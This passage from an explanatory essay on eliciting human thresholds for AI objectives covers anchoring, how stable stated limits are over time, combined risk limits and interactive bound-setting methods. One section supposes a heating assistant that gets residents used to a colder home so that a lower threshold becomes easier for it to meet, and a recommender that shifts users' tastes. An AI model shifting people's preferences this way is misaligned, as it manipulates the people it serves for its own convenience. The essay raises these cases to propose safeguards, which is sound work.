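However, Braun and colleagues ran the two surveys about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random. Opinions about spraying were almost identical in both, which makes the comparison more credible, but a randomized experiment would be better. When the researchers asked some of the same people again, the answers were about equally stable, with correlations of 0.45 for single numbers and 0.42 for ranges. These figures are not directly comparable because one group was asked again after a month and the other after a year.

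The designer must also decide which end of a range to use. For a limit on spending, the lower end is the cautious choice, since the person is sure they would pay that much, but it had the weaker link to people's opinions, at −0.14. Collecting only single numbers doesn't solve this problem, because the designer can't tell where in a person's range the number lies. In earlier research, people's single answers lay near the middle of their ranges for coffee and near the bottom for chocolate.

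### Constructed or badly measured

One reading of these results is that people often construct a preference while answering, an idea associated with researchers including Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, John Payne and James Bettman. Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* reprints Ariely and colleagues' paper. The other reading is that the person has a real preference and the question measures it with error.

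If the error were purely random, an irrelevant number would not change a group's average. It plainly did in the time trade-off and noise experiments, though not in the wine experiment with dice. A more plausible version lets the question pull the answer in one direction:

answer = *t* + *k*(*s* − *t*) + random error,

where *t* is the person's true threshold, *s* is the starting point and *k* is the strength of the pull. With *k* at 0.19, this roughly reproduces the overall effect in the Norwegian study, although it wrongly predicts that answers would keep rising in the upper half of the scale.

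The two readings differ more clearly in what they predict about later answers. If people have a true threshold, they should get closer to it with experience, and a new number should displace an old one, whereas if they construct a threshold, their first answer should become a precedent for the rest. Ariely and colleagues tested this by playing 44 people three different sounds that were about equally unpleasant. Before people priced each sound, the researchers asked them about a payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents, with the amounts increasing for some people and decreasing for others. For the third sound, people who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while people who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first number influenced their answers more than the most recent one, as the constructed reading predicts.

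But people's answers had some basis in real preferences. When participants in another of the noise experiments ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number they had seen made no difference to its rank. They seem to have known how unpleasant the sound was, but not what avoiding it was worth in dollars. The link between people's ranges and their opinions about spraying also suggests that they had real preferences to measure.

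The evidence fits best with a mixture of existing preferences and influence from the question, and the explanation in *Coherent Arbitrariness* is close to this. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She would refuse to pay $40 however the question is asked. At $25, which is inside her range, she might accept or refuse, but once she has accepted, she has to value that bottle and any better one at $25 or more. On this account, a question can move a threshold a long way only if the range is wide. The range may be narrow for the price of fruit and very wide for the acceptable chance that a delivery robot knocks someone over. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, argue that people may sometimes not even have a settled view of whether an experience is good or bad.

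### What reduces the effect

Many researchers randomise the starting point so that the errors do not all go in the same direction. Augestad and colleagues recommend this as an improvement, but they did not test whether it brings answers closer to the truth, and they note that it can still distort them. Under the formula above, with starting points that average 0.5, a mild condition whose true value is 0.9 comes out at 0.82, and a terrible one at −0.3 comes out at −0.15. Randomising also does not help an individual user, who gets only one starting point.

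Letting people see that the number is random may help more. A designer could have users roll dice for the first offer, as the wine sellers did. The evidence comes from only a few studies, mostly of goods and lotteries, so someone would need to test this on risk limits.

Practice seems to help less than one might hope. In the first noise experiment, people heard the sound before naming a price, and they named prices nine times. After each answer, the computer asked whether they would accept five cents less or five cents more, and pointed out any contradiction. Their prices fell after the first few rounds, but the gap between the groups did not shrink. Hearing the sound had not given these people a firm price for it. Information can still correct mistaken beliefs, as it did for the knee patients who expected too much from surgery.

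*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports smaller effects when people had a financial incentive or when researchers tried to counteract the bias. It is hard to arrange an incentive for a threshold that has no correct value. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which tested 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring when they had other demands on their attention and when the anchor was more extreme. It therefore makes sense to ask for thresholds when people can concentrate, and to avoid extreme first offers.

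If a question's starting point will inevitably bias the answers, the designer can choose the direction of the bias. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how the public values health gains at different ages, begins every comparison with 100 patients in each group, so that any bias favours treating the ages equally. For a limit on harm, a designer could start from a strict level so that any bias favours a stricter limit. Starting a second group of respondents from a lenient level would also be useful, because a large gap between the two groups' limits would suggest that the question had determined much of the threshold.

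## Whether thresholds hold over time and changing circumstances

A person asked what outcome they would accept may give a different answer a year later, even if the question is well worded. The answers may differ at random, as they could if the person answered twice in one afternoon, or the person's threshold may have changed because their circumstances did. An AI system should ignore random variation but may need to act on a real change, and two answers alone aren't enough to tell which has occurred.

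### The same question four times

Researchers who repeat questions about the value of health care mostly wait less than six weeks, and in the Australian shoulder study they waited one week. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) followed 909 dental patients in Scotland and northeast England for three years. The patients were in a trial of how often dentists should scale and polish teeth. At the start and once a year after that, they marked the most they would pay for this treatment on a card with set amounts from £0 to £75.

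The average amount patients chose began at about £19.75 and stayed within 35 pence of that in each later year, after the researchers adjusted for changes such as becoming exempt from dental charges. But only 142 patients (15.6%) chose the same amount every time. The table shows the gap between each patient's highest and lowest answers. Near the middle of the card, for example, one step was from £10.50 to £15.

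| Steps between highest and lowest answer | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| One | 32.7% |
| Two | 24.4% |
| Three | 17.4% |
| Four or more | 9.9% |

About as many patients raised their answers as lowered them, so the changes cancelled out in the average. Most of the movement also looks random. The share of patients two or more steps from their first answer was 27.5% after one year, 30.5% after two and 29.3% after three, whereas a steady drift in people's real limits should have made that share keep growing. A lasting change of mind in the first year would produce the same pattern, so some of the movement may still have been real.

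A stable average may be enough for a public standard. A health service assessing whether the treatment is worth its cost to patients as a group would reach much the same conclusion in any of the four years. But a personal assistant that books appointments for one patient relies on her own answer, which can change even when the average is stable. If she gives a maximum of £20 this year and £15 next year, the assistant will accept a price of £18 under the first answer and refuse it under the second, even if her teeth and income have not changed.

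The assistant could keep her earlier answers instead of replacing them. If the errors in four answers are independent, their average has half the typical error of a single answer. Her answers also show where she is unsure. If they have ranged from £15 to £20, the assistant can book at £12, decline at £25, and ask her about £18.

However, stability over three years does not show that the answers were right. At the start, patients in England, where charges were higher, were willing to pay about £2.40 more than patients in Scotland, so some may have been reporting a familiar price. The card was also the same every year, so its numbers could have influenced the answers in the same way each time. The respondents were regular dental patients who had volunteered for a trial, and fewer than half of the trial's participants answered all four times. Limits for an unfamiliar AI system may well change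 more over time.

### How much income is enough

The effect of changing circumstances is easiest to study with a threshold that nearly everyone has thought about, such as the smallest income on which their household could make ends meet. Economists began asking people for this figure in the 1970s. The answer depends only on what each household believes it needs, unlike the budgets that some groups draw up for a minimum living standard.

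Goedhart, Halberstadt and colleagues (1977), in *The Poverty Line*, found that heads of families named higher minimums when they had higher incomes and larger families. For a family of a given size, the relationship was roughly

log *m* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> log *y*,

where *y* is the family's income and *m* is the minimum it names. If *b*<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 1, richer families name a higher minimum, but it is a smaller share of their income. There is then exactly one income at which the two are equal. This fixed point is

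log *y*\* = *b*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *b*<sub>1</sub>),

and Goedhart and colleagues proposed it as the poverty line.

Suppose everyone names 100 times the square root of their income as the minimum, so that *b*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5. Someone with an income of 40,000 names 20,000, and someone with an income of 2,500 names 5,000. Income and minimum are equal only at 10,000. A designer who asked the first two people how much income a system must secure would get figures that differ by a factor of four, even if both households needed the same things.

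The usual argument for the fixed point is that people misjudge what they could live on until they have to do it. Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt (1985) explain this with a thought experiment in *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures*. Applied to the invented case, it starts by cutting the richer person's income to the 20,000 she called the minimum. Once she is used to living on 20,000, she will name about 14,100. If her income is then cut to 14,100, she will in time name about 11,900, and after a further cut to 11,900, about 10,900. Her stated minimum stops falling only when it equals her income, at 10,000.

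This argument relies on a comparison between rich and poor people to predict what happens when one person becomes poorer. Rich people may differ in other ways, and some of their high minimums reflect commitments they can't easily escape. *An Evaluation of Subjective Poverty Definitions* (de Vos and Garner, 1991) estimated *b*<sub>1</sub> at 0.43 for the United States in 1982, so a household with twice the income of an otherwise similar one named a minimum about 35% higher. The link was somewhat stronger in the Netherlands. But when de Vos and Garner accounted for fixed expenses such as housing, energy and insurance, the American estimate of *b*<sub>1</sub> fell to 0.38, because households with higher fixed expenses named higher minimums.

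Someone with a large mortgage may be right that she could not manage on 10,000 next month, but she might manage on it in three years, after moving house. Such a threshold needs a date, because a system that records only the amount will keep applying it after the mortgage is gone.

De Vos and Garner also doubted that the fixed point marks poverty. It was more than twice the official poverty line for most household sizes in the United States, compared with about 20% above the official minimum in the Netherlands.

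### When a household's own income changes

Kapteyn and colleagues had better evidence on adaptation, because they used interviews with the main earners of 616 Dutch households in March 1980, 1981 and 1982. They assumed that people judge an income by comparing it with incomes they have known, both their own and other people's, and that recent years count for more. For a household whose size doesn't change, their estimates amount to

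log *m*<sub>t</sub> = 0.42 log *y*<sub>t</sub> + 0.21 log *r*<sub>t</sub> + 0.37 log *m*<sub>t−1</sub> + constant,

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the household's income over the past year, *r*<sub>t</sub> is the typical income of the people it compares itself with, and *m*<sub>t−1</sub> is the minimum it named a year earlier. Its own income has about twice the influence of other people's, and most of the adjustment happens within two years.

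A household that has lived on 40,000 for many years might name a minimum of 28,000. If its income then halves while everyone else's stays the same, the equation predicts that it will name about 20,900 after a year on the lower income, 18,800 after two years, and eventually 17,600. By its own threshold, the household can't make ends meet after one year but can after two, on the same income. Its threshold never falls by as much as its income did, because it also depends on other people's incomes, which haven't changed.

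A separate Dutch survey is consistent with this delay. De Vos and Garner found that households whose income had recently fallen a lot named higher minimums than households with stable incomes.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The model's form is an assumption, and Kapteyn and colleagues had to use age, education and employment to guess whom each household compared itself with, and these turned out to be poor guides. In a comment printed with their paper, the economist Harold Watts doubted that anyone knew what question people were really answering. He also asked how people could know others' incomes well enough to make the comparisons, since few people disclose what they earn.

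If the model is even roughly right, a system that simply follows a moving threshold can go wrong whether the threshold rises or falls. The Dutch interviewers also asked which incomes people would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good. Kapteyn and colleagues put these labels on a scale from 0 to 1, with "good" at 0.75 and "very good" at about 0.92. As a person's income rises, so does the income she would call very good. By their estimates, no steady income can keep someone above 0.76. A system told to provide whatever its owner currently calls "very good" would therefore have to keep raising her income forever, so its goal would be unbounded over time even though it is bounded at any given moment.

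A stated minimum can keep falling if a system repeatedly gives people only that minimum. In the model, when a household and everyone it compares itself with have the same steady income, the household's stated minimum is about 88% of that income. If a system gave them all exactly this minimum, waited until they were used to it, and asked again, the new minimum would be 88% of the lower income. After five rounds, everyone would be living on about 53% of their original income, and each cut would have met the threshold in force at the time. Kapteyn and colleagues point out that the poverty line has no fixed point when poor people compare themselves only with other poor people. They also doubt that the model holds once people can't afford enough food, so the fall would presumably stop somewhere.

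A system that serves one household is less likely to cause this, because the household can still compare its income with its neighbours'. A system that sets conditions for a whole population could take away the neighbours' incomes too, leaving the household without that comparison.

### Illness and age

Ill people may change their minds about what treatment is worth having, and a mistake can be impossible to correct. Most of the evidence is about which treatments people want, and rarely about a number they would accept. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used a long-running American survey to follow 5,646 older adults who had said whether their living will asked for limits on treatment. Within eight years, 700 of them, about one in eight, had changed their preference.

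An instruction left unchanged for eight years would thus still have matched what most of these people wanted. But yes-or-no answers can miss a change in someone's threshold. If a man will accept treatment with up to a 40% chance of severe disability, and later only up to 20%, he will say yes both times to a treatment with a 10% chance.

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who were asked about their care preferences at the start of the study and again after 12 and 24 weeks. They rated most aspects of care as about equally important each time. Extending life mattered less to them than other aspects, and its rating was less stable. The aspect they ranked first also tended to change, which makes it harder for a designer to know which threshold to give up last. Preferences were more likely to change when people became aware of a change in their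 health. A system that asks again based only on a new diagnosis could therefore do so before the person has understood what it means. Since the study began after the illness, it can't show what these people would have said while they were well.

Doctors who help patients plan their care also have to decide when to ask again. International guidance recommends regular review, but Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that the evidence is unclear on how often to do this, what to cover and which patients to put first. Only eight of the 39 original studies they analysed measured preferences before and after an event. The studies seldom included people over 80 or people from ethnic minorities, so the gaps in the evidence are largest for some of the people who might most need a review.

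People can sometimes say in advance how their threshold should change. In *Determinants of the acceptability of health problems in different ages*, 194 people marked the health they would still find acceptable at different ages, on a scale where 100 is the best health they can imagine. The average fell steadily from 93 at age 30 to 57 at age 80. A designer could collect a schedule like this instead of a single number, so the system would not have to infer why its user had become less demanding. But answers depended on people's own age and health, so a healthy 30-year-old may forecast poorly what she will accept at 80.

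### Follow, hold or ask again

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates the general problem with Alice, who originally wants her AI assistant to favour healthy food and later wants something else. The assistant can follow her original preference or respect the autonomy of the person she has become. With thresholds, it can also ask her for a new one, but she may not be the best judge of a change that the assistant caused.

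The case for following Alice's new threshold is that she has to live with the result now. Her old limit may rest on an income she no longer has, or on a guess about an illness she has since experienced. If she changed her threshold because she learned something, holding her to the old one preserves a mistake. Following the new threshold also avoids demands that have become impossible, such as keeping a household on 28,000 when it earns 20,000.

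Keeping the old threshold protects against random changes and against gradually accepting worse outcomes as each small loss comes to seem normal. It also lets people commit to a limit in advance. For example, someone who limits her spending on takeaways probably does so because she expects to want more of them on a Friday night. Keeping the old threshold makes most sense for limits on serious harm, where being too strict for a while does little damage compared with relaxing the limit by mistake.

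Kapteyn and colleagues note that a welfare system that paid everyone their own stated minimum would at first owe an enormous sum to the former top executive of a bankrupt firm. Watts replied that formerly rich people tend to have savings, credit and well-off relatives, so a sensible policy would rarely pay them more. A personal assistant spending the executive's own savings could reasonably start with her high minimum and lower it as she adjusts, but a public system has good reason not to start there.

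Each time a system asks someone for their threshold again, random error can change the answer. More than half of the dental patients had at least two steps between their lowest and highest answers. If an assistant could ask at any time and act on the most generous answer, it would raise many people's spending limits even though nobody had changed their mind. The designer should therefore decide in advance when the system may ask and how it will use the answers. For spending, it might average the last few answers. For a risk of serious harm, it might tighten the limit after one stricter answer but relax it only after two looser ones given some weeks apart.

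A system should not rely only on a fixed timetable to decide when to ask people for their thresholds again, since a household can lose half its income the day after its yearly review. It could reasonably ask after a large change in income, after a move, or when a person realises that their health has changed. It should also ask before doing something irreversible that falls within the range of the person's past answers. After a loss it may have to ask more than once, because the Dutch estimates suggest that a person's answer will still be changing in the second year.

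### Thresholds that the system moves

None of these policies is safe if the system can shift what people are used to. Suppose an assistant has to keep a house at 20 degrees or more on a tight energy budget. It lets the temperature slip to 19 for a winter, then asks the residents again, and they say 19 is fine. Even a bounded objective can reward this, because a lower threshold is easier to meet.

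In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish ordinary, permissible changes in preference from manipulation, and argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. The homeowner might be glad to get used to 19 degrees if she had asked for help with her heating bills, but angry if she found out that the assistant had accustomed her to it to make its own task easier. So a designer could ask her which of her thresholds the assistant may try to change, and in which direction.

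The designer could also judge each winter by the threshold that applied when it began, so that the assistant gains nothing that winter by lowering the threshold the person gives next year. This removes only one incentive, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a system optimising for a person's current preferences may still shift them in undesirable ways. For instance, a recommender that serves people's current taste for short videos may shorten their attention spans even if it gains nothing by doing so.

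*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes directly capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a given period. The first cap would stop a sudden push, and the second would stop gradual drift, such as the heating slipping half a degree every winter. Both caps are also thresholds that somebody has to supply, and enforcing them requires separating the system's influence from everything else that changes a person's answers.

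It may be nearly impossible to tell whether an AI system has shifted a single user's threshold, since so many dental patients moved two or more steps without one. It is easier across many users, because random movements cancel out. The dental trial shows how such a check could work. It randomly offered patients no treatment, one a year or two a year, and van der Pol and colleagues compared how their answers changed. After three years, patients offered two treatments a year were willing to pay £1.09 (about 6%) more than at the start, while those offered none had not detectably changed. The pattern was uneven, as patients offered one treatment a year would pay £1.36 less after the first year but then nearly returned to their starting point. With the owners' consent, the company behind a heating assistant could likewise randomly assign homes to slightly different temperatures and compare the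 lowest temperature the owners would accept a year later.

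## Setting several thresholds together

A homeowner may accept 19 degrees if it lowers her heating bill, and a higher bill if it keeps the house at 21. Her heating assistant can't determine from these answers whether she would accept a cold house and a high bill together. The threshold technique has the same problem. Corazolla and colleagues looked for a separate limit on each risk of gene therapy, but a patient who chooses the therapy takes on all its risks at once.

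### Counting the benefit twice

A maximum acceptable risk is the highest probability of a harm that a person would accept in exchange for a stated benefit. Researchers can calculate it from a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between invented treatments that differ in several ways at once. One treatment might relieve more pain but cause more bleeding. From the pattern of choices, the researchers estimate how much each improvement adds to a treatment's appeal and how much each risk takes away. These preference weights have no natural unit, but they share a scale, so a benefit can offset a harm. If a benefit adds *B* units and each percentage point of a harm takes away *c* units, then

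maximum acceptable risk = *B* / *c*.

*Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) gives an example with a benefit worth 5 units and two harms that each subtract 0.5 units per percentage point of risk. If only one harm is possible, a risk of up to 5 / 0.5 = 10% is acceptable. But a treatment with a 10% risk of each harm subtracts 10 units, twice what the benefit is worth. Each limit is calculated by setting the whole benefit against a single harm, so applying both limits counts the benefit twice.

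The simultaneous threshold counts it once. With risks of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> per cent, a treatment is acceptable if

0.5*p*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*p*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 5, or *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 10.

Risks of 5% and 5% are just acceptable together, as are risks of 7% and 3%. Two risks of 7% are unacceptable together, although each is well below its separate limit.

Halving both limits works here only because every percentage point matters equally. People may instead mind the first few points most, or mind each further point more than the last. Fairchild and colleagues also give example weights for these cases. The table shows the limits those weights imply for a benefit worth 5 units.

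| How much people mind each extra point | Highest risk of one harm alone | Highest equal risk of both |
|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | 10% | 5% each |
| Less as the risk rises | 4.5% | 1.9% each |
| More as the risk rises | 11.9% | 8% each |

In the middle row, half of the separate limit is 2.25%, but allowing 2.25% of both harms comes to 6 units, which is too much. In the bottom row, halving the limits would be needlessly strict. A designer can't tell which row applies from a survey that finds only the separate limits.

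Fairchild and colleagues also used the choices of 419 patients in a study of heart failure devices. A device could improve patients' physical functioning but increased their risk of death and of severe bleeding within 30 days. The lowest level of each risk in the study was 1%. To improve from the second-worst to the second-best of four levels of functioning, patients would accept an increase of either 2.0 percentage points in the risk of death or 3.7 points in the risk of bleeding. By the published weights, a device that added one point to the risk of death could still add about 3.1 points to the risk of bleeding.

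But the weights also imply that patients slightly preferred a 2% risk of bleeding to a 1% risk, which is almost certainly random error. Applied literally, the weights would let a device reach the limit on risk of death and still add about 1.6 points of bleeding risk. A simultaneous threshold combines the errors in all its weights, so a designer should check it for implausible results like this before giving it to a system. The weights are also averages, and an individual patient may trade death against bleeding quite differently.

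When people would trade outcomes off against each other, separate ceilings on harms are too lenient, but separate floors on benefits are too strict. Suppose a treatment has a burden of 5 units and two benefits, each worth 0.5 units per point. Someone asked about either benefit on its own would require 10 points of it. A system that required 10 points of both would reject a treatment that delivered 5 points of each, even though that is enough to make up for the burden.

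A designer who can ask about only one risk at a time could set the others, in each question, at the levels the system is likely to produce instead of at zero. In the first example, someone who already faces a 5% chance of one harm would accept only a 5% chance of the other. This method requires a decent forecast of what the system will do, and it becomes laborious with many dimensions. Choice experiments have the same problem, since they typically include no more than two or three risks to avoid overtaxing respondents.

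### Limits that trade off and limits that don't

Separate limits on two harms form a box, because neither limit changes with the level of the other harm. In the example with equal costs, the box runs from 0% to 10% on each side, but the acceptable outcomes fill only the triangle below the line *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> = 10. Half of the box is therefore unacceptable, and with three such harms the unacceptable share rises to five-sixths.

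A fully bounded objective gives a system no reason to avoid the unacceptable half of the box. A system that also maximises something, such as speed, may have a reason to enter that half, because it will use up both allowances if taking risks makes it faster. Setting both limits at 5% would exclude every unacceptable outcome, but also half of the acceptable ones, including 8% of one harm with 1% of the other.

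The better remedy is a sloping limit on the total, which an aspiration set can include as one of its flat sides. But a set that includes two outcomes must also include every point between them, which is a problem for people who mind the first few percentage points of risk most. By the weights in the table's middle row, they would accept a 4.5% chance of either harm alone but not the halfway point, a 2.25% chance of each. For these people, a designer has to leave out some acceptable outcomes to exclude the unacceptable ones.

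A box is the right shape when limits are absolute, meaning that no gain elsewhere makes up for crossing one. For example, a smoother drive can't make up for an electric car's empty battery. Simon's rule treats every threshold as absolute. A person can also have both separate and combined limits, such as refusing any treatment with more than an 8% chance of either harm or more than 10% in total.

*Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (Hawkins and Armantalab, 2026) describes a theory in which people choose in two stages. They first check the options against their goals, such as whether a food is healthy, tasty and cheap, and then balance those goals to pick one of the remaining options. Absolute limits would belong to the first stage and trade-offs to the second. Models based on goals have predicted choices more accurately in some applications, but we can't tell from this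 how many people have limits they would never trade away.

The medical surveys give a rough idea of how many people have absolute limits. Between 6% and 33% of people refused a treatment even if it always worked, and most participants in the end-of-life interviews never switched, whatever benefit they were offered. These figures are probably too high, because some people might have changed their minds for a larger benefit, and others may have seen no need for treatment. They also concern whole treatments rather than a limit on one dimension. Still, the share of people with absolute limits seems to depend so much on what is at stake that a designer can't assume one figure for every task.

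A choice experiment with the usual additive weights can hide absolute limits. The calculation assumes that a large enough benefit makes up for any harm, so a person who would never accept more than a 5% risk of death looks like someone who just strongly dislikes that risk. It is safer to ask directly whether any benefit would persuade the person to accept a higher risk.

### Asking for more than is feasible

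People may call a limit absolute before they know what they must give up to keep it. The systems researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki doubted that every requirement in ordinary decisions is as strict as a mathematical inequality, since people can overcome some of them by ingenuity or by giving up other resources. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) describes a more flexible approach in which the computer user acts like a boss who tells the staff what to achieve, looks at their plans, and then accepts one or changes the request.

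The procedure appears in an earlier paper, Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, and goes as follows.

1. The user sees the best level that each objective could reach if nothing else mattered.
2. The user enters a desired level for every objective, whether or not the combination is feasible. Together these levels are the reference point.
3. The computer returns the feasible outcome that matches the request best, along with one alternative for each objective.
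4. The user accepts one of these outcomes or enters new levels.

There are several ways to define the best match. One of the simplest gives each outcome the score

min { ρ · min<sub>i</sub> (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>), Σ<sub>i</sub> (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>) },

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is what the outcome delivers on objective *i*, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the desired level, and ρ is at least the number of objectives. The computer picks the outcome with the highest score. A negative best score means that the request is infeasible, and a positive one means that there is something to spare.

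For example, the baker whose rent went up asks for 300 customers a week and a profit of €700, which she can no longer have. The table uses steps of 50 customers and €100 of profit, with ρ = 2.

| Feasible outcome | Customers, steps from request | Profit, steps from request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 customers, €700 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 250 customers, €600 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 300 customers, €500 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
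| 350 customers, €200 | +1 | −5 | −10 |

The computer offers her 250 customers and €600, which splits the shortfall between the two goals. To find alternatives, it raises one desired level at a time by the distance between her request and this offer, about 1.4 steps. Raising the customer goal leads to 300 customers and €500, and raising the profit goal leads to 200 customers and €700. In Selten's procedure, she would have reached one of these last two outcomes by choosing in advance which goal to give up, but here she can see all three before deciding.

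The first offer depends on the units, as it did for the household whose fruit order had become too expensive. If the computer measured profit in steps of €25, it would first offer her 200 customers and €700. Wierzbicki treats the choice of scale as a technical matter, because a user who keeps changing the desired levels can reach essentially any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no objective can be improved without making another worse. But Wierzbicki also reports that users accept an offer very soon. If they stop after one or two rounds, the choice of scale partly determines the outcome.

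Wierzbicki acknowledged in 1979 that reference points had not yet been widely tested in applications. Quick acceptance is encouraging if people are recognising a good outcome, but they may just be tired of adjusting numbers. In that case, they would probably react very differently to living with the result.

This method suits a designer who wants to learn what someone would accept, but it would be a poor goal for an AI system because the computer keeps improving the outcome whenever a request leaves room, instead of stopping at good enough. An accepted offer is also too strict to serve as a set of thresholds. If the baker accepts 250 customers and €600 and the designer sets these as her minimums, no other outcome in the table meets them. The designer still needs to ask how much less the baker would accept.

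### A target and a limit for each objective

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method in which the user enters both numbers from the start, a soft bound as the target and a hard bound that the outcome must not violate. The paper's main example is brachytherapy, which treats cancer with a radiation source placed inside the body. A clinician might aim to cover more than 95% of a tumour but insist on more than 90%, and aim to keep the bladder dose below 513 centigrays but insist on less than 601.

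The program returns a small set of efficient treatment plans that fit these bounds, and the user changes one bound of either kind before the next round. A clinician who sees that 95% coverage keeps pushing the bladder dose towards 601 may lower the coverage target or even the minimum. The hard bounds are therefore fixed only until the user decides to move them. That is sensible for a doctor exploring plans, but a designer who takes limits from such a session should ask the user which ones they would never move.

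The program treats every stated bound as a noisy reading of one true bound, which helps if the user's answers vary at random but helps less if the user has learned something between answers. Suppose a clinician starts with a bladder limit of 601 and tightens it to 561 after seeing the plans. If the program weights both statements equally, its best estimate is 581, which is above the limit she just gave. The program also assumes that when users move a bound, they are most interested in plans near the new value. This is plausible for a target, but someone who tightens a limit on harm may well want to stay far from it.

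Chen and colleagues tested the method in three ways. In simulations, artificial users followed fixed rules to find a hidden ideal outcome within ten rounds, and the method often got closer to it than methods based on comparing or ranking options. They then recruited 21 online workers to choose AI-generated magazine covers with an assigned balance of realism and vivid colour. By the second round, the workers had seen better options with bounds than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings, though both differences were only just statistically significant. The advantage over ranking only a few top options was not statistically significant.

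The workers rated bounds as the most expressive method, at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2.58 to 3.58 for the others. They also rated bounds as the most demanding, at 3.75 for effort compared with 2.25 to 3.00. The researchers had told them what balance to look for, so the experiment shows that people can use bounds to reach a given goal, but not that the bounds people choose for themselves are stable or valid.

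One feature of the program searches just beyond a hard bound and shows the user what moving it slightly would gain. Chen and colleagues measured confidence by dividing the number of the round that first contained a good option by the total number of rounds. The average was 0.80 with this feature and 0.62 without it. They take a high score to mean that people stopped soon after finding something good, but the score also rises when people find a good option later. Someone who finds one in round 8 and stops in round 10 scores 0.8, while someone who finds one in round 1 and stops in round 2 scores 0.5. The workers' own ratings are easier to interpret, and they showed more trust in the full method than in any of the others.

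The most realistic test had one expert plan treatments for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes for each search. Chen and colleagues scored each plan against the one doctors had approved, with 1 meaning equally good on average. Plans found with bounds scored 1.11, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for plans found with comparisons or rankings. For one patient, the expert used bounds to find a plan that beat the approved one on both tumour coverage (96.0% against 95.6%) and bladder dose (436 against 458 centigrays). Results from one expert can't show how clinicians in general would do. A plan could also break the limit on one organ and still get a good average score by doing well on the other objectives.

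### Comparing options instead of naming limits

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) ask people to compare options instead of giving numbers, arguing in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that people find comparing easier than scoring. Their program shows only feasible options, because impossible ones could create unrealistic expectations. The user either picks the better of two options or sorts each new one into a growing ranking, and the program uses those answers to choose the next option.

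Most of the 50 online workers who tried the program with job offers preferred ranking, although they answered according to an assigned description of what they should want. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used their own judgement to choose from 75 settings for a busy area, which computer simulations had shortlisted. The 11 objectives covered delays and queues in different directions. Both experts chose the same setting when they used ranking, but different ones when they used pairwise comparisons. Two people are too few to establish which method is more reliable, but the result shows that a method can affect whether experts seem to agree.

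Comparisons show which option a person likes best, but not how much worse an option could be and still satisfy them. An expert who ranks one traffic setting first may find the next twenty acceptable or reject them all. A designer could turn the ranking into thresholds by also asking the expert to mark the last option they would accept. With 11 objectives, though, the expert might have to reject many options before the designer could tell which delay was too long.

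### Testing a list of limits at once

Someone who is unsure of a limit can also submit several. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager choosing between rules for reordering stock. She wants low probabilities of yearly costs exceeding $1.4 million and of running out of stock during the year. Ideally both probabilities would be at most 1%, but if no rule achieves that, she might consider 5%, 10% or 20% for costs and anything from 1% to 20% for running out.

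She enters all these thresholds, and the program simulates each rule until it can determine which thresholds the rule meets. The test for a 10% limit on running out of stock works roughly as follows.

1. It simulates a year under the rule and notes whether stock ran out.
2. It draws a random event that has exactly a 10% chance of happening.
3. It repeats both steps and counts how often each event happens.
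4. If the random event gets far enough ahead, the rule passes. If running out of stock gets equally far ahead, the rule fails.

The required lead is the smallest whole number *H* for which

1 / (1 + θ<sup>*H*</sup>) ≤ the permitted chance of error,

where θ sets how close to the threshold a rule can be before the verdict stops mattering. With θ = 1.5 and a permitted error of 1%, the lead must be 12. The same simulated years serve for every threshold on the list, and at most two thresholds per constraint add to the chance of error, so a long list costs little extra.

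With θ = 1.5 and a limit of 10%, the guarantee covers only rules whose true risk is at most 6.9% or at least 14.3%. Between those values, either verdict counts as correct, so a rule with a 14% risk can pass. If the manager means 10% as a strict limit, the designer needs to choose a smaller θ or test a threshold of 6.9%, which makes the guarantee against wrongly passing a rule start at 10%. The person who supplies the limit should know about this margin, because 10% sounds exact to someone who doesn't.

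The results cover every combination of thresholds, so a designer can use more than one box. In the example of two equal harms, a person might accept any outcome within 8% and 2%, within 5% and 5%, or within 2% and 8%. Together these three boxes contain 74% of the acceptable outcomes and no unacceptable ones, while the 5% and 5% box alone contains half. People may find it easier to judge three concrete combinations than to state an exchange rate between harms.

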